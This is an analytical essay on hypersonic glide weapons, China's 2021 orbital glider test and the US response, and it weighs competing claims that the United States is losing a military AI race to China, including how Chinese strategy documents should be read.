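"Hypersonic" means at least five times the speed of sound (Mach 5), or about a mile per second. Warheads on long-range ballistic missiles have flown much faster than that for decades. The new feature of hypersonic glide vehicles is their flight path. A ballistic missile's rocket burns for a few minutes, and then the warhead coasts through space, reaching an altitude of more than 1,000 kilometers on a typical intercontinental flight before it falls. A hypersonic glide vehicle starts on the same kind of rocket but soon drops back into the upper atmosphere, pulls out of its dive and glides at about 50 kilometers or lower, where it can use the air to steer.

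The air also slows it down. Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, used data from the HTV-2, an experimental American glider that flew in 2010 and 2011. It produced about 2.6 times as much lift as drag. A rough calculation shows how quickly such a glider loses speed:

1. At 6 kilometers per second, gravity pulls the glider down at about 9.7 meters per second squared. Following the curve of the Earth accounts for 5.6 of this, so lift must supply the other 4.1.
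2. Drag is lift divided by 2.6, so the glider loses about 1.6 meters per second of speed every second.
3. At 3 kilometers per second, the Earth's curve accounts for only 1.4. Lift must supply 8.3, and the loss doubles to 3.2 meters per second every second.

In Tracy and Wright's model, a glider that starts at 6 kilometers per second loses half its speed over 6,000 kilometers. They also compared a glider with a ballistic warhead launched on an identical rocket. Over intercontinental distances, the glider arrived somewhat sooner than a warhead on the usual high arc but later than one on a depressed trajectory, which is lower and flatter. Countries that want a faster intercontinental strike can therefore get one without a glider.

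Gliders shorten the warning from ground radar, which cannot detect a low-flying object until it is within a few hundred kilometers. But satellites can detect the rocket launch, and the glider gets hot enough to shine brightly in infrared. Tracy and Wright calculate that even older American warning satellites could detect a fast glider for the first 19 minutes of its glide, about three-quarters of its maximum range. Pentagon officials were less confident. *Hypersonic Weapons*, a report for Congress (Sayler 2024), quotes former Pentagon research chief Michael Griffin as saying that hypersonic targets are 10 to 20 times dimmer than the objects American satellites normally track. Both could be right, since a satellite might detect a glider well enough to warn of an attack but not track it well enough to guide an interceptor.

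The glider's main advantage is that defenders cannot easily predict where it is going. But a glider turns by rolling to point some of its lift sideways, which makes it sink into thicker air and lose speed and range. Gliders also fly too low for many defenses to reach. A later paper by Wright and Tracy, *Hypersonic Weapons*, explains that the main American long-range interceptors cannot hit anything below about 100 kilometers. THAAD, which protects smaller areas, cannot hit anything below about 40 kilometers, and gliders slower than Mach 10 fly below that altitude.

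These results depend on which glider is modeled, because one with a higher lift-to-drag ratio would keep its speed longer. Breaking Defense (2021) questioned whether the HTV-2, which last flew in 2011, was a good model for newer gliders. Wright and Tracy estimate that the newer American design has a ratio of about 2.2, lower than the HTV-2's. Estimates for Chinese gliders are less certain.

### What China tested

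The 2021 flight combined a glider with fractional orbital bombardment, in which a rocket puts a weapon into low orbit and the weapon comes down on command. *China Tested Hypersonic Capability, U.S. Says* (Bugos, 2021) reports that the Soviet Union deployed such a system in the 1970s. The weapon can approach the United States from the south, away from the early-warning radars that watch the Arctic. A glider can then steer to targets well to the side of the orbital path.

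The southern route to the United States is slower than the northern one. The 2021 flight covered about 40,000 kilometers in a little over 100 minutes. At that average speed, a southern route of about 29,000 kilometers from China would take more than 70 minutes, compared with about half an hour for a missile on a northern route. Satellites could still detect the launch.

The *Financial Times* published its story on October 16, 2021. According to a Reuters summary in the Cyprus Mail (2021), five unnamed sources said the glider had missed its target by about two dozen miles and that China was far more advanced than American officials had realized. The story dated the flight to August, but later reports put it on July 27 and described a second test on August 13. China's foreign ministry said the flight was a routine test of a reusable spacecraft.

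The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2022) contradicted this. It described an ICBM-range glider and judged that China had probably shown it could field an orbital weapon. In another passage, quoted in The War Zone's *More Details On China's Exotic Orbital Hypersonic Weapon Come To Light*, the report said that the glider came down in China and narrowly missed its target. Axios' *New details emerge on Beijing's hypersonic weapons test last summer* (2021) reported that General John Hyten, the second-ranking American officer at the time of the test, had called the result "close enough." If the reported distance of 24 miles was right, that was generous, because a one-megaton warhead exploding that far away would do little damage to its target and a conventional warhead would do none. But this was the first Chinese flight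 of its kind, and later versions could be much more accurate.

The biggest open question is what the glider reportedly released over the South China Sea. Bugos (2022), in *Chinese Hypersonic Glider Said to Fire Projectile*, quotes the satellite tracker Marco Langbroek, who asked whether the object was a missile or just a spent rocket stage or discarded service module. It is also unclear whether China intends to deploy the orbital weapon. In its 2024 report, quoted by The Maritime Executive, the Pentagon still said only that China was "probably" developing one.

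### "Very close" to a Sputnik moment

On October 27, 2021, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, confirmed the test in a television interview. According to Janes' *China tests hypersonic weapon, US JCS chairman confirms*, he said he had seen newspapers call it a "Sputnik moment" and added, "I don't know if it's quite a 'Sputnik moment ..."

A week later Milley narrowed the comparison, explaining that Sputnik had been entirely new in 1957, whereas the United States had been working on hypersonic missiles for years (Bertuca, 2021, *Milley says China's 'very significant' hypersonic test creates 'strategic instability'*). He still thought that the test, together with China's other military advances, was evidence of a shift in power.

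Other officials went further. Hyten said the weapons looked designed for a first strike and complained that the test had not created the urgency that Sputnik had. Griffin, who had left the government, said the United States was in an arms race and had not started it. Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall was more careful. In September he had spoken of possible Chinese "strikes from space," but after the story broke he said he had been talking about what was feasible.

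Hyten's concern was reasonable, because a surprise attack from the south could destroy radars, command posts and bombers on the ground. But American missile submarines at sea would survive and could still retaliate.

### Was China ahead?

China was clearly ahead in fielding gliders. It declared the DF-17, a medium-range missile that carries one, operational in October 2019, about seven years before the United States fielded its first battery. But the 2021 flight that alarmed US officials involved a different weapon, which China was still not known to have fielded years later.

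China was also testing more often. Shortly before retiring, Hyten said that in about five years the United States had carried out nine hypersonic tests and China "hundreds," according to Breaking Defense's *'Hundreds' Of China Hypersonic Tests Vs. 9 US*. The difference was large even if he was counting loosely. But his period left out the American glider flights of 2010 and 2011, and the number of tests is a better measure of effort and experience than of how well the weapons work.

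A lead in one type of weapon changes the military balance only if it lets a country do something important that it could not do before, and its rival cannot compensate. The orbital glider does not meet that standard, because China could already hit the United States with ordinary ICBMs, and American defenses could not stop a large attack. The Pentagon's 2022 report attributes China's interest in such weapons partly to worries about future American missile defenses. On that view, the glider mainly preserves a threat China already had.

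The case for taking the DF-17 seriously is stronger. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *China Delivers a Hypersonic Shot Across the Bow* argued that China clearly led in hypersonic development and that the United States and its allies had far more potential targets than defenses. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) puts the missile's range at 1,500 to 2,000 kilometers. That is enough to threaten many American and allied forces in the western Pacific, where the United States has been strengthening its missile defenses.

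China could already attack many of those targets with ballistic missiles, so its lead in gliders mattered most if American defenses could stop many of those missiles. Suppose China fires 40 missiles at a base whose defenses can't stop gliders. If the defenses would stop half of the ballistic missiles, switching to gliders doubles the number of hits from 20 to 40. If they would stop only a tenth, switching raises the number from 36 to 40.

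The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Hypersonic Weapons and Alternatives* (January 2023) compared gliders with ballistic missiles whose warheads can maneuver near the end of their flight. It found that gliders would probably be no better at reaching their targets unless the ballistic missiles faced highly effective long-range defenses. Buying 300 gliders and maintaining them for 20 years would cost $17.9 billion, compared with $13.4 billion for the ballistic missiles. Wright and Tracy likewise found that maneuvering warheads on depressed trajectories performed better than gliders in many cases.

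This argument is a better reason not to copy China's gliders than not to worry about them. The budget office noted that no potential U.S. adversary had deployed highly effective long-range defenses. The United States has long-range interceptors, so gliders may be more useful to China than to the United States. However, Chinese ballistic missiles could also use decoys against those interceptors.

William Hartung, a critic of Pentagon spending, compared the alarm over the test to the missile gap. China had fielded gliders first, so the comparison is unfair to those who said so. It better fits those who treated that lead as a sign of overall American military inferiority, because they left out the rest of the American force, as Symington's witnesses and Kennedy had done.

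### The American response

Before the test, Congress had already accelerated hypersonic programs in its defense bill for fiscal year 2019, and the Pentagon had requested $3.8 billion for hypersonic research for 2022. The request for 2023 was $4.7 billion. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon's figure for hypersonic weapons was $6.9 billion in 2025, but the 2026 request fell to $3.9 billion. The categories may not match exactly, but spending apparently rose for several years and then fell nearly to its 2022 level.

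The results were mixed:

| Program | Service | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hypersonic Conventional Strike Weapon | Air Force | Canceled in 2020 |
| Air-launched Rapid Response Weapon | Air Force | Several failed tests; in early 2023 the service said it did not plan to buy any |
| Hypersonic Air-breathing Weapon Concept | Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency | Successful final test in January 2023, but only an experimental cruise missile |
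| Hypersonic Air-Launched Offensive missile | Navy | Canceled because of its cost |
| Dark Eagle | Army | First battery in the field by November 2026 |

Sayler reported in early 2024 that the Pentagon still had no formal long-term acquisition program for any hypersonic weapon, which suggested that the Pentagon might not have decided what the weapons were for. Tracy and Wright suspect that the United States pursued them partly because it did not want to be behind a rival in any class of weapon. The weapons also had a military use, since gliders could attack heavily defended targets that might soon move. The Congressional Budget Office accepted that use but thought that many missions did not require such fast strikes.

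The Army planned to field Dark Eagle, which has a reported range of 1,725 miles, by the end of September 2023. *America's Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon (LRHW)* (Feickert and M'Bai, 2026) reports that the booster failed in October 2021, a test of the whole missile failed in June 2022, and crews called off two launches in 2023 after preflight checks. The missile first flew successfully from launch to target in June 2024 and did so again that December. Another launch succeeded in March 2026. In November 2026 Lieutenant General Frank Lozano said the first battery was "fully fielded," according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

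A Dark Eagle battery has four launchers and up to eight missiles. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that each missile would cost $41 million in an order of 300, and Army officials expected the first eight to cost more apiece. Eight missiles would therefore cost at least $328 million, which makes Dark Eagle too expensive for all but a few important targets. In 2025 the Army's chief of staff told Congress that the Army was about to test long-range missiles at a tenth of the price.

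In its hurry, the Army originally scheduled only three flight tests before fielding its hypersonic weapon, although the Congressional Budget Office warned that engineers needed extensive flight testing to learn how materials and electronics would cope with temperatures of up to 3,000 degrees Fahrenheit. In March 2023, *U.S. Faces Wins, Losses With Hypersonic Weapons* (Bugos, 2023) reported that budget analysts in the Pentagon and Congress were sharply criticizing the accelerated effort.

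But when the flights failed, the Army delayed the weapon instead of fielding it untested. *US Army's Dark Eagle hypersonic weapon fielding delayed to year's end* (Judson, 2023) quotes the Army's acquisition chief, Doug Bush, as saying "We're finding problems" and adding that it was good to find them. Hyten wanted the Pentagon to test more often and accept more failures, as it had decades earlier. The schedule seems to have made the Army promise too much too early, but there is less evidence that it led the Army to skip planned tests. Even so, three successful flights are not many for a new weapon, and Feickert and M'Bai note that Congress remains concerned about further operational testing.

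The Pentagon also wants better defenses against gliders. They are among the intended targets of Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned missile defense system for the United States. Such defenses could worsen the security dilemma, since American missile defenses are one reason China wanted gliders and orbital weapons. Experts disagree about whether a defense against gliders is feasible or affordable. The physicist James Acton, whom Sayler quotes, thinks the United States could plausibly adapt its THAAD missile defense system to stop gliders but could not afford enough batteries to protect the whole continental United States.

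## Who says the United States is losing a military AI race, and what do they claim?

In October 2021, the *Financial Times* revealed China's glider test and interviewed Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the US Air Force's first chief software officer. Chaillan said the United States would have no fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years, and that in his opinion the AI contest was already over. He mostly blamed American failings, such as weak government computer security and Google's reluctance to work with the Pentagon. Fox News' *Former Pentagon official 'not surprised' by Chinese launch* quotes his resignation letter: "While we wasted time in bureaucracy, our adversaries moved further ahead."

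Chaillan knew the Air Force's software problems well, and his complaints about them may all have been justified. But slow American progress does not show that China is ahead unless China is moving faster.

Americans had been making similar claims since 2017. Most of them fall into four groups, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| China is ahead now | Chinese units already use AI to do important things that American units cannot match |
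| China will be ahead by a certain date | China keeps improving faster than the United States until then |
| China adopts AI faster | New software reaches Chinese units sooner, and they use it well |
| China would win if America slowed down | The delay is long enough to cost the United States its lead, and China does not slow down too |

### How a Chinese goal became an American forecast

In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Herman, a historian at the conservative think tank Hudson Institute, later wrote that the plan had "mobilized the nation to dominate this new technology."

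That November, Eric Schmidt, the executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, told a conference in Washington that China would catch up with the United States in AI by 2020, be better by 2025 and dominate the industry by 2030. Schmidt attributed this timeline to the Chinese government, but its plan set goals, which are only weak evidence of what will happen.

The date by which Schmidt predicted China would be ahead has passed. In 2026 The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, reported estimates that openly available Chinese models were about three to seven months behind the best American ones. China had come close, as Schmidt predicted, but it had not overtaken the United States in the leading models.

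Later that month the China specialist Elsa Kania published *Battlefield Singularity*, a study of Chinese military writing on AI. The title refers to a point at which combat becomes too fast for people to follow. Kania urged the American military to recognize China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), as a true peer competitor. Her study became a standard source for warnings about a race, although in 2018 she argued that it was misleading to call what countries were doing with AI an "arms race".

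The Pentagon and Congress soon took up the subject. In April 2018 Michael Griffin, then the Pentagon's research chief, told senators that the department was "not short of innovators; we're short of time," according to The Washington Times (2018). Al Majalla's *Can the Pentagon Win the AI Arms Race?* reported that many people feared the United States was already trying to catch up. That year's defense act ordered a strategic plan for military AI, and CNAS's *New defense policy a reminder that US is not alone* (2018) found that the act's AI provisions reflected concern about competition with China.

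The same act created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt chaired. In its final report of March 2021, the commission warned that America was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era, and it wanted the American armed forces to be "AI-ready" by 2025. It said China could become the world's AI leader within ten years if current trends continued. That condition made the forecast more careful than Schmidt's in 2017. The ten years end in about 2031, so the forecast could still prove right.

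### Claims that China is already ahead

Few well-known public figures have said outright that China is ahead in military AI, and those who have often cite evidence about something else. In August 2024 the retired admiral Gary Roughead, a former head of the US Navy, wrote in Air Force Times that "in many respects, China is already ahead" in the military AI race. He mainly cited ship and aircraft production, writing that China's navy had grown by 30 ships in a year while the American navy added two, and that China was building 100 J-20 fighters a year.

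These figures are about hardware and do not show how either military uses AI. By Roughead's numbers, the United States was building more fighters than China, about 135 F-35s a year, though only 60 to 70 were for the US Air Force. He also wrote that Chinese ships, aircraft and technology were "not as good as ours."

In February 2024 Andrew Moore, a former Google executive who advised the US command for the Middle East on AI, told a government symposium that China had surpassed the United States in several areas. The Washington Times (2024) reported that he and other specialists warned the Pentagon against overestimating its advantage. Moore's opinion deserves attention because he had worked with commercial and military AI, but he was not an entirely independent source because he had also served on Schmidt's commission.

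The Center for the National Interest's *The Cost of Second Place in the AI Race* claims in its introduction to an interview that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lead by some measures. It also notes that American companies are adopting them. This could matter to armed forces because they can run such models on their own computers, but it is evidence of the technology available to the PLA, not of what its units use.

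The American government did not claim in 2026 that China was ahead in AI. In the March threat assessment, as quoted in The Cipher Brief, the intelligence agencies called China "the most capable competitor in this field" and said it aimed to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030, which implies that the United States still led. In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese officials were willing to have useful discussions about AI "because we are in the lead."

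### Claims that China adopts faster

The Cipher Brief argued in 2026 that the real gap was in how quickly each country could put its technology companies to work for its military, rather than in the models. It said China could do this "tomorrow", while the United States had to pass a bill first. This claim exaggerates the American obstacle, since the Pentagon already had AI contracts. It also assumes that Chinese companies and officers can quickly turn a government order into useful software.

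The article also mentions that the United States ranks 24th in the world in AI adoption, at 28 percent, compared with 61 percent in Singapore. But these figures measure civilian use, and the comparison with Singapore doesn't show how the United States compares with China.

People who make these claims have better evidence that American adoption is slow. Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon policy chief, said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2023) that the Pentagon was good at finding and testing new technology but struggled to produce it at scale. In Defense One's *'All hands on deck' moment in the US-China AI race* (2025), Radha Plumb, who had led the Pentagon's AI office, warned that the United States might lose its technological superiority unless it developed and deployed AI faster. Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argues in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial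 Intelligence Adoption?* that the Pentagon is in a "scaling trap", in which large organizations run impressive pilot projects but fail to expand them.

Even a small difference in adoption speed could matter more than the American lead in models. Suppose that American units take five years to put a new kind of AI to good use, and that Chinese laboratories match each American advance seven months later. The PLA would be first to use the technology well if it needed less than four years and five months to adopt it, or about 12 percent less time than the Americans. If the PLA took six years, the American military would be 19 months ahead, much more than the seven months between the laboratories.

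### Claims that China would win if America slowed down

In August 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of Pentagon research and engineering, said at an event in Washington held by the news site Breitbart that US military and economic superiority would be at risk if the country did not lead in AI. The Russian state agency RIA Novosti reported the remark under the headline *Китай может обойти США в технологической гонке по ИИ, заявили в Пентагоне* (2026) ("China could overtake the US in the AI technology race, the Pentagon says"). But in the remarks it quoted, Michael described the consequences of losing the lead and did not say how likely that was. In GovCIO Media's *U.S. Faces New Era of AI-Driven Conflict With China*, he called China the top competitor but said the United States was ahead.

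In August 2019, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), told reporters there was a "real risk of not moving as fast as China" unless the government worked more closely with industry and universities. This earlier warning also ran under a headline about losing, in Business Insider.

Others have argued against restricting AI on the grounds that the United States could lose the race. At a May 2025 hearing, Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to innovate faster, not to burden AI developers with European-style regulation. In *A retired general's warning*, Dees (2026) argues that rivals keep building while the United States debates which military uses of AI to permit.

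This argument is strongest when a delay is long and affects something that determines how quickly a military can use AI. Three months of testing may cause no delay if units need five years to adopt a system and can train while it is tested. But a military that would otherwise update its software every week could fall far behind if each update had to wait three months.

Speed also has to matter more than the mistakes that come with it. Bob Work, a former deputy defense secretary and the vice chair of Schmidt's commission, has asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' "Terminators" made bad decisions but made them faster. A fast, imperfect machine can be better than a slow, careful person at missile defense, where a person may have only seconds to react, but it often isn't better at choosing which building to bomb.

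### Who stands to gain?

Many of these speakers had something to gain from being believed:

| Speaker | Interest when making the claim |
|---|---|
| Schmidt | Held a large stake in Alphabet, which develops and sells AI |
| Griffin and Michael | Ran the Pentagon's research office, which benefits from larger technology budgets |
| Roughead | Wanted money for new Air Force and Navy fighters, and sat on the board of Northrop Grumman, a contender to build the Navy's |
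| Cruz | Was arguing for lighter regulation |
| Bessent | Was defending the administration's talks with China |

Companies also have an interest in the general argument. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told President Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America must win the AI war." Scale sold data for training AI systems and already had Pentagon contracts. Axios reported in 2023 that Silicon Valley stressed fears of China when lobbying Congress to stay "hands-off."

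The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) found that nine AI contractors had increased their spending on defense lobbying from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Between 2022 and 2024, the companies and their employees also increased their campaign contributions to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy by about 60 percent. They still spent far less than the five largest defense contractors. Some of the increase would be expected of companies that had little military business ten years earlier, and the totals do not show what their lobbyists said about China.

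Gap claims can also create work for people who don't mean to exaggerate. A May 2026 War on the Rocks article about nuclear weapons describes how analysts search for "gaps" in deterrence, and how these gaps lead to studies, congressional requirements and new weapons programs.

Someone who stands to gain from a claim has a motive to choose alarming evidence and leave out the rest, which is a good reason to check the claim. But the claim can still be true, as the US Air Force's accurate missile forecast of 1963 showed. Roughead's article is weak support for a Chinese lead in AI because its evidence is about ships and aircraft, not because he has a connection to a defense company.

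Michael had a reason to stress the danger from China and Bessent had a reason to stress American strength, yet both said the United States was ahead. Because their interests differed, their agreement is better evidence than either statement alone, although both were speaking about AI in general.

### Those who reject the race

*Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in July 2022, compared warnings of an "AI gap" with the missile gap. It argued that the United States and its allies dominated advanced chips, influential AI research and the competition for talent. These were good reasons to doubt that China had overtaken the United States in AI research, but they did not show which military was better at using AI. The article also repeated the nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg's mistaken claim that the 1961 intelligence estimate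 counted four Soviet ICBMs.

A 2019 Carnegie Endowment essay likened the fear of falling behind China to earlier fears of the Soviet Union and of Japan's economic rise in the 1980s. Japan may be the closer comparison, because its companies beat American ones in several industries, but Japan did not overtake the United States as a whole.

Shanahan is an especially useful source because he stood to gain from talk of a race. Before taking over the JAIC, he led Project Maven, the Pentagon's first major effort to use AI on drone video. In the JAIC's *Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan Media Briefing on AI-Related Initiatives* (2019), he described the center's mission as accelerating the adoption of AI. Yet in the U.S. Naval War College's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Director Tells Naval War College Audience*, he called AI a strategic competition, not an arms race.

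During the same visit, Shanahan also said that China's military was "sprinting" to use AI in everything it did. He argued that the American military needed to adopt AI faster whatever China did. After retiring, he told senators in *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan* (Shanahan, 2023) that AI could prove as important as the agrarian and industrial revolutions. On the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Shanahan, 2025), he again challenged the idea of an arms race and discussed the need for cultural change inside the Pentagon.

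Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger, led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. In an October 2025 interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, he said the US-China contest in military AI is "clearly not an arms race" in the academic sense of two rivals driving each other to abnormally high military spending. He said AI was "not even a priority," citing a Bloomberg estimate that it accounted for about 1 percent of the American defense budget.

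Scharre calls the contest an "adoption competition," in which the military that finds better ways to use AI gains the advantage. He expects both militaries to have access to roughly the same AI, with the leading American laboratories perhaps six to twelve months ahead. But he thinks the American military is at least five years behind those laboratories, and maybe ten, so that lead means little on the battlefield. He says it is not clear which military has the advantage.

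His spending figure is weaker evidence than his point about adoption. One percent of the American defense budget is still billions of dollars, and whether there is an arms race depends on how fast spending is growing and why. The estimate was also a couple of years old, and it left out the much larger sums that private companies spend on AI the military can later buy. His point about adoption gives equal reason to doubt confident claims that China is ahead and confident claims that the United States is.

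Scharre also explains that the argument is hard to settle because countries can count each other's ships and aircraft but cannot easily tell whose drone-control software is better. The Bulletin's 2022 article cites the engineer Missy Cummings, who warns that AI advances are fairly easy to fake, so a country might spend heavily to match an ability its rival does not have.

### The case against complacency

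In *AI isn't the future of our national security. It's the present*, Dunford (a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff), Townsend (a former White House homeland security adviser) and Morell (a former acting CIA director) call the margin between the United States and China "razor thin." They argue that early advantages in AI will compound. In the Daily Signal's printing of the article, they warn that those who hesitate will be left behind "permanently."

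If they are right about compounding, the United States could lead now and still fall behind. In an invented example, American military AI starts at 100 points and improves by 20 percent a year, while China's starts at 80 and improves by 30 percent. China would pull ahead in less than three years. Anyone who looked only at the starting scores would call the worry inflated.

The word "permanently" is harder to defend. Chinese laboratories started behind American ones but have stayed within months of them, which suggests that a follower in AI can keep up by copying. Military skill may be harder to copy because it comes from years of training and experiment. If so, a slow start could leave the United States behind for several years, which would be dangerous during a war even if it eventually caught up.

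Secrecy is another reason for caution. Carlos Perez, a security specialist quoted in The Cipher Brief, notes that China has unreleased models, so the gap may be smaller or larger than it appears in public comparisons. The United States has also failed to foresee real advances by rivals, including the first Soviet atomic bomb and, more recently, the speed of China's nuclear build-up.

Responding to an exaggerated threat can still be reasonable. The Bulletin's 2022 article calls the fear of a Nazi atomic bomb mistaken, because Germany decided against a crash program in June 1942. But it also says American scientists were "surely right" to press ahead that year, given how little they knew about the German effort.

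If Scharre is right that both militaries will have similar AI, the country that can build more drones and ships to carry it may have the advantage, and China's shipbuilding capacity is far larger than America's. Roughead's production figures are better evidence for this argument than for the claim that China already leads in AI.

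## What do Chinese strategy documents and military writings prove?

Warnings about Chinese military AI often begin with a Chinese document, as Eric Schmidt's forecast did in 2017. These documents are good evidence of what Chinese leaders want and what Chinese officers are discussing, but much weaker evidence of what the PLA can already do.

### Who writes what

| Text | Author | Best evidence of |
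|---|---|---|
| Party congress report, every five years | Communist Party leaders | National priorities |
| Five-year plan | Party leaders and the government, with the legislature's approval | What ministries and local governments must work on |
| AI development plan of 2017 | State Council, China's cabinet | Goals for research and industry |
| Defense white paper | The government, partly for foreign readers | How China wants others to see its policy |
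| Textbooks and dictionaries of military terms | PLA academies | What officers learn |
| Theory articles in the *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' official newspaper | Officers and military scholars | Ideas under discussion |
| Journal articles | Officers, engineers and academics | Technical problems that specialists see |

The texts with the most authority are usually the least specific. The State Council's 2017 AI plan, translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), set goals for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries in AI by 2020, lead the world in some AI technologies by 2025 and reach world-leading levels generally by 2030. Most of the plan concerns civilian uses, from factories to care for the elderly. The State Council hoped AI would be widely used in several fields, including defense, by 2025, but the plan has only one short section on military uses, which calls for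 AI to support command decisions, simulations and equipment. The State Council also acknowledged that China still trailed developed countries in basic theory, algorithms and high-end chips.

In October 2017, Xi Jinping told the 19th Party Congress that the PLA should basically complete its mechanization by 2020 and its modernization by 2035 (China Daily, 2017). He also called for faster development of an "intelligent" military, but set no separate date for it. In the next congress report, in October 2022, Party leaders promised to "speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities." The official English text, in NPC Observer's *20th Party Congress Report* (2023), also mentions goals for the PLA's centenary in 2027, but does not specify which AI capabilities they require.

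### Intelligentized warfare and systems warfare

Intelligentized warfare is the PLA's term for a form of war in which AI is central to sensing, deciding and striking. Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, a study for the American research organization CNA, describe how Chinese authors place it at the end of a sequence:

1. In mechanized warfare, machines replace human strength, and armies want vehicles and weapons that go farther and hit harder.
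2. In informatized warfare, networks connect those machines, and each side tries to gather information and deny it to the other.
3. In intelligentized warfare, AI takes over some of the work that people did with the information, such as recognizing targets, predicting enemy moves and steering unmanned weapons.

The stages overlap, so an army can work on all three at once. Chinese authors expect speed to be the main benefit of the third stage. A commander who can observe, decide and act faster than the enemy can keep the enemy reacting to a situation that has already changed.

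Systems warfare is the idea that the side with the better combination of sensors, networks, commanders and weapons will win, even if its individual weapons are no better. An army practicing it would first link its own forces so that one unit's sensors could guide another unit's missiles. It would then attack what connects the enemy's forces, such as data links and command centers. The enemy's surviving ships and aircraft might be unable to fight as a group. AI could help with both steps by combining data quickly and finding weak points that people had missed.

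One scenario in these writings is the "Trojan horse" operation. An unmanned vehicle travels secretly through the deep sea, waits near an important target or narrow passage, and then attacks by surprise. Other authors imagine thousands of cheap drones attacking together until the defenders run out of expensive interceptors.

Chinese specialists have also explained why this would be hard. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites some who think long-range underwater data links may be impossible and others who say that sensors have difficulty telling military ships from civilian ones in crowded waters. A hidden vehicle might therefore miss an order to attack or to call off an attack, and it might target the wrong ship. The scenario shows what kind of weapon some officers would like, but it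 is not evidence that China has one.

### How one passage supports two readings

Chinese leaders have mostly written about what they want the PLA to become, whereas Khrushchev falsely claimed that his factories were already mass-producing missiles. Readers err when they treat the Chinese goals as achievements. When Party leaders promise to "speed up the development" of a capability, they imply that the work is unfinished.

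Translation can make a goal sound larger or smaller. In DigiChina's version of the 2017 plan, China would be "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. In China Daily's *人工智能规划(réngōngzhìnéng guīhuà): Artificial intelligence plan* (2017), it would be "one of the major" centers. Both translations are defensible, because *zhuyao* can mean either "primary" or "major" and the Chinese phrase does not show whether there would be one such center or several. *China's AI Ambitions*, from the European Chamber, a business group, goes further than either and restates the target as China being "the dominant global player." China Daily, a state newspaper, had a reason to make China sound unthreatening, and the European Chamber had a reason to get its members' attention. The European Chamber added that a plan does not guarantee success, though State Council papers often prompt local governments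 and companies to act quickly.

Commentators also read the 2022 party congress report in two ways. The Strategist's *Xi's CCP congress speech indicates a major push towards military intelligentisation* treats the promise of unmanned forces as a sign of determination. The Diplomat (2022) gave more weight to Xi's instruction to "study" intelligent warfare and noted that most military uses of AI were still at an early stage. The two readings are compatible because a country can push hard for capabilities it does not yet have.

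The government's 2019 defense white paper is easier to misread. Jamestown Foundation's *The Chinese Military Reforms and Transforms in the "New Era"* translates one sentence as saying that intelligentized warfare "is on the horizon." Quoted alone, this could sound like a warning that the PLA is nearly ready to fight such a war. In context, the sentence describes a worldwide trend, and the white paper says the PLA still lagged far behind the world's leading militaries. That admission also served to justify higher military spending at home and make China look less dangerous abroad.

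### What the systematic studies found

One officer's alarming statement proves little, because PLA officers disagree with one another. Three studies provide better evidence because they examine large groups of articles.

Pollpeter and Kerrigan searched for "intelligent warfare" and "military intelligentization" and analyzed 52 articles published between October 2017 and December 2020. The *PLA Daily* published 69 percent of them. The articles' writers shared no definition of intelligent warfare, so Pollpeter and Kerrigan inferred that the PLA had probably not yet settled on a doctrine. Most of the writers expected people to stay in command, at least of major decisions, while a minority thought machines would eventually replace them.

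The support for human command may be partly political, since several authors relied on the Marxist and Maoist teaching that people decide wars. Articles of this kind can also be unreliable on technology. One author repeated a claim that the US military had used a brain-control weapon to make Iraqi insurgents surrender in 2007.

Bresnick used more technical sources. He searched a Chinese academic database for articles from 2020 to 2022 that combined AI with terms such as "weapon" or "deterrence," and read the 130 relevant ones. He then focused on 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of these, defense industry researchers 16 and academics at civilian universities 12. The other 11 had different affiliations or listed none.

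| Area | Weaknesses the authors describe |
|---|---|
| Data | The military keeps some records on paper; China has not fought a war in over 40 years, and exercises are a poor substitute |
| Sensors | Chinese products are well below the best foreign ones |
| Networks | Units often cannot send data to processing centers in real time, and enemies could jam or hack the links |
| Standards | Developers build systems separately, so the systems may not work together |
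| Testing | Nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation, and common test standards are lacking |
| Trust | Users cannot see why an AI system recommends something, and may be unable to control it |

Some of these problems affect every military, and American officials have described similar ones. Poor data, sensors, standards and testing may be more serious for the PLA. Most of the writers also thought the United States was ahead.

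The study has two limits that could make the PLA look weaker than it is. Bresnick chose the 59 articles because they discussed obstacles, so they cannot show how common such doubts are. He also counted recommendations as signs of weakness, reasoning that Chinese authors could damage their careers by criticizing the PLA openly. That inference is often sensible, but an engineer may recommend better sensors without implying that the current ones are deficient.

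The articles are also old for a study of AI. They describe AI as able to handle only narrow tasks with clear limits, which is no longer true. Their complaints about data are probably less outdated than those about AI itself, because better models would not digitize the navy's paper records or give the PLA combat experience.

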